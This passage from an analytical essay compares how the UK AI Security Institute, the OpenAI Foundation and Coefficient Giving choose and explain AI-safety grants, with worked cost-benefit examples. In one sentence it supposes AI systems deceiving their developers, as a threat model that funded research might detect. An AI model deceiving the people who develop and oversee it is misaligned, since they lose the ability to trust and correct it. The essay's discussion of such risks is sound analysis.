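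The institute had meanwhile opened other programmes, including a £5m Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000, described in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The fund covers some of the same topics as the systemic projects, including failures of AI in finance, health care and energy, but it opened in March 2025, only weeks after those projects were due to start, so their results can't have guided it. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* also treats the two as separate programmes.

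The Challenge Fund asks for research that would not happen without its money, an improvement on the systemic grants, whose four criteria left this out. It normally pays only after a project has finished and the institute has approved a final report, which protects public money but discourages small organisations that can't pay their staff in the meantime.

A change of priorities may explain the missing phase. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that when the institute changed its name, its mandate narrowed towards national security and no longer covered the concerns of civil society. Grants to study workplaces, courts and schools fit the older mandate better. The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, since the institute did not cancel the 20 projects and has not publicly linked the two decisions.

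The first phase is worth less without a second. Suppose four of the 20 projects each identified a measure that would avoid £5m in losses for a further £1m. A second phase could then spend £4m to avoid £20m in losses. Without it, society gets that benefit only if another funder notices the results and pays for the next step.

### The OpenAI Foundation's four areas

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit attached to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In spring 2026 its chair, Taylor, said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1bn over the following year in medical research, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", its term for preparing society for the risks of AI. It has also made a longer-term commitment of $25bn to medical research and AI resilience. The foundation has not said how it will divide either sum.

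Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the resilience programme. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, names four initial areas:

| Area | What the foundation plans to support |
|---|---|
| Biology | Measures that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and early detection |
| Cybersecurity | Defences for important organisations that can't afford them |
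| AI model safety | Independent evaluators, public means of checking that deployed models are safe, and research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) |
| Young people | Independent research on how AI affects learning, relationships and development |

He says the foundation chose areas at "the intersection of large, near-term risks and immediate impact", which combines the size of a risk with how soon a grant could help. Some plans within each area rest on further arguments. Because AI could help attackers make many kinds of pathogen, the foundation prefers defences that don't depend on guessing which one they will use. In cybersecurity it argues from neglectedness, favouring organisations with few resources because large companies can pay for their own protection.

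The stated reason does not show why these four areas are better than others. Payment fraud is also a large, near-term problem, and banks can introduce some remedies quickly, but it isn't on the list. Not all the plans would have an immediate impact, either. The work on young people begins with research, and it will protect children only after parents, schools or companies act differently. Taylor's update a few months earlier named only three areas, without cybersecurity. Zaremba describes AI as rapidly reshaping that field, which may be why the foundation added it.

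Zaremba also notes that cities became safer from fire through hydrants, fire departments and building codes, and that electricity became safer through circuit breakers, testing laboratories and common standards. These examples support having several layers of protection, but they are less useful for deciding which layer to fund next because they don't show how much each one contributed.

The foundation was finalising more than $130m in resilience grants when Zaremba wrote, and he promised to publish the details soon. He did not name the recipients or say how much each area would get. Neither he nor Taylor gave a list of rejected areas, an estimate of harm avoided, or the criteria for choosing between applicants. Readers can therefore see which risks the foundation takes seriously, but not whether it compared air cleaning with vaccines, or either with DNA screening.

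### A funder with a stake in the company

The foundation's resources come largely from its stake in OpenAI. Taylor says the company's recapitalisation, which changed its ownership structure in autumn 2025, opened the way to "significant resources". The foundation therefore has a conflict of interest when a measure would help society but reduce OpenAI's profits.

The conflict could be large. Suppose a foundation owns a quarter of a company worth $800bn, and a new liability law would prevent $5bn of harm but cut the company's value by 1%, or $8bn. The foundation's stake would lose $2bn, about 15 times the $130m in grants that Zaremba announced. If the foundation wanted to protect its endowment, it would have a strong reason not to study whether the law's benefits exceeded its full costs, which it would want to know if it cared only about society.

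The conflict could affect which kinds of intervention get funded, as well as which applicants. Better air filters and stronger hospital networks reduce harm without limiting what OpenAI can sell, whereas licensing, compulsory insurance and slower release could limit it. Three of the four areas consist mainly of adaptation or research on AI's effects. The fourth, model safety, is the most likely to produce findings that embarrass the company.

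The foundation's answer must be inferred from its stated aims. Taylor describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and promises support for independent testing. Zaremba says that the companies' own spending on model safety is not enough and calls for independent institutions. Funding evaluators who are free to publish bad results about OpenAI's models would be good evidence of the foundation's independence. But neither announcement explains who would decide on a grant that could hurt OpenAI, or whether people with a financial interest in the company would take part.

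The stake also gives the foundation a reason to prevent some disasters. A serious accident with an OpenAI model would lower the company's value, so protecting the endowment and protecting the public sometimes require the same measures. The two goals conflict most when harm to other people doesn't cost the company money.

### Coefficient Giving's research areas

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the funder behind the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. It has published the reasoning behind its request for proposals on technical AI safety. It gives applicants a summary of the research areas it wants to fund, with eligibility criteria and suggested projects for each. A separate part explains the threat models (accounts of how AI could cause serious harm) that informed those choices. Coefficient Giving advises newcomers to start there "to understand our motivations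 in selecting research directions".

This arrangement lets readers dispute a particular step. They might accept that AI systems could deceive their developers but doubt that a given line of research would detect the deception. Readers cannot do this with the UK competition, because the institute let applicants choose the problem and did not publish its reasons for each award.

Coefficient Giving judges first submissions for AI governance work mainly on three criteria and leaves its other criteria for a full review. The first is the theory of change, an account of how the project would reduce harm. For a study of DNA screening, the account might be that the study produces a better test, the test becomes the basis for a standard, suppliers adopt the standard, and an attacker then can't buy a dangerous sequence. The second is the applicant's track record. The third is strategic judgement, roughly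 the ability to tell which goals are worth pursuing and to adjust when circumstances change.

These criteria don't require reviewers to estimate the loss avoided per dollar, but reviewers could estimate it using the steps in a theory of change. If each of the four steps in the screening example has a 50% chance of working, the chance that all four work is about 6%. One drawback of giving weight to track record is that it favours people funders already know, while the UK programme set out to find people funders had overlooked.

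Coefficient Giving has also long described its approach as "hits-based giving", accepting that many grants will fail as long as a few succeed on a large scale. Suppose one $1m grant has a 90% chance of avoiding $5m of loss, and another has a 10% chance of avoiding $100m. The second avoids more than twice as much loss on average ($10m against $4.5m), although it will probably achieve nothing. A funder that made 20 independent grants of the second kind would have an 88% chance of at least one success.

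Committee review can work against daring proposals. If three reviewers give one scores of 10, 10 and 2, it averages 7.3 and loses to a safe proposal that gets an 8 from each. A funder that wants occasional large successes could reserve some of its budget for proposals that reviewers disagree about.

### How the three approaches compare

| | AI Security Institute | OpenAI Foundation | Coefficient Giving |
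|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the topics | Applicants, within a broad field | The foundation | The funder, with suggested projects |
| What it explains in public | Criteria, stages and winners | Reasons for its four areas | Threat models, research areas and eligibility |
| Use of numbers | Reviewers' scores, which it did not announce | Budgets only | A framework that can be numerical, with first-stage criteria that rely on judgement |
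| Attitude to risk | Many small, exploratory grants | Preference for immediate impact | Accepts likely failure for a chance of great success |
| Follow-up | Quarterly updates and a final report, but no visible second phase | No plan announced for measuring results | Past results count through the track record |

Of the three programmes, the institute explained the most about its procedure, and Coefficient Giving explained the most about why it considers a topic important. Both matter because a fair competition can select good answers to a minor question, and a well-argued list of topics can still lead to weak projects. The OpenAI Foundation has the most money and has explained the least about how it chooses.

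None of the three has published a ranking of its options by expected loss avoided per dollar. That is understandable for early research, since a false estimate could be worse than none. It is harder to excuse for large purchases of existing technology, such as air-cleaning equipment, because a funder can find out the price and test how well the product works.

### Why a list of awards is a poor guide to priorities

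A funder's grants alone don't reliably show its priorities. Six of the UK's 20 winning titles mention agents, but whether the institute favoured that subject depends on how many people applied to study it.

| Applications on agents, out of 300 | Success rate for agents | Success rate for everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15% | 5% |
| 90 | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | 4% | 9% |

The same six awards would show a preference for agents in the first row, no preference in the second and a preference for other subjects in the third. The institute has not announced how many applications it received on each topic.

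A topic's absence from the awards is just as ambiguous. None of the winning titles mentions biosecurity or insurance, although the AI Security Institute had suggested projects on both, including AI tools for screening synthetic DNA. If only three of the 300 applications concerned biosecurity and each had an average chance of success, there was an 81% chance that none would win. With 30 such applications, the chance would have been 13%, so the lack of an award would suggest that reviewers disliked the topic or the proposals. Some people may also not have applied because their projects needed three years or £1m, and the grants were for 12 months and £200,000.

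Staff time also affects which projects get funded. At the UK's maximum grant, $130m would pay for roughly 480 projects (at about $1.35 to the pound). At the UK's success rate, a foundation would have to review some 7,000 applications to choose them, and then monitor every project. In spring 2026 the OpenAI Foundation was still recruiting staff and looking for an executive director. A small team with a large budget has good reason to make a few big grants to established organisations, even if smaller grants would achieve more per dollar.

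Funders' choices also depend on what other funders support and what they already do themselves. Several kinds of model evaluation ranked near the top in the survey of 53 experts, but the institute's systemic grants excluded work on models themselves. The institute already tests models with its own staff, so the exclusion doesn't mean that it considers such tests unimportant. Similarly, if the OpenAI Foundation began spending heavily on biosecurity, Coefficient Giving might reasonably move some of its own money elsewhere. Its awards would then make biosecurity look like a lower priority, when the field had only become less neglected.

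Funders could make their records more informative with little effort. They could publish the number of applications and the success rate for each topic, and describe the strongest proposals they rejected, with the applicants' permission. They could also ask rejected applicants a year later whether they had found funding elsewhere. If most had, the funder's decisions had less effect on which projects went ahead than the list of awards suggests. For the British grants, publishing application numbers and success rates would need no new permission, because the AI Safety Institute told applicants in 2024 that the bodies running the review might publish anonymised totals.
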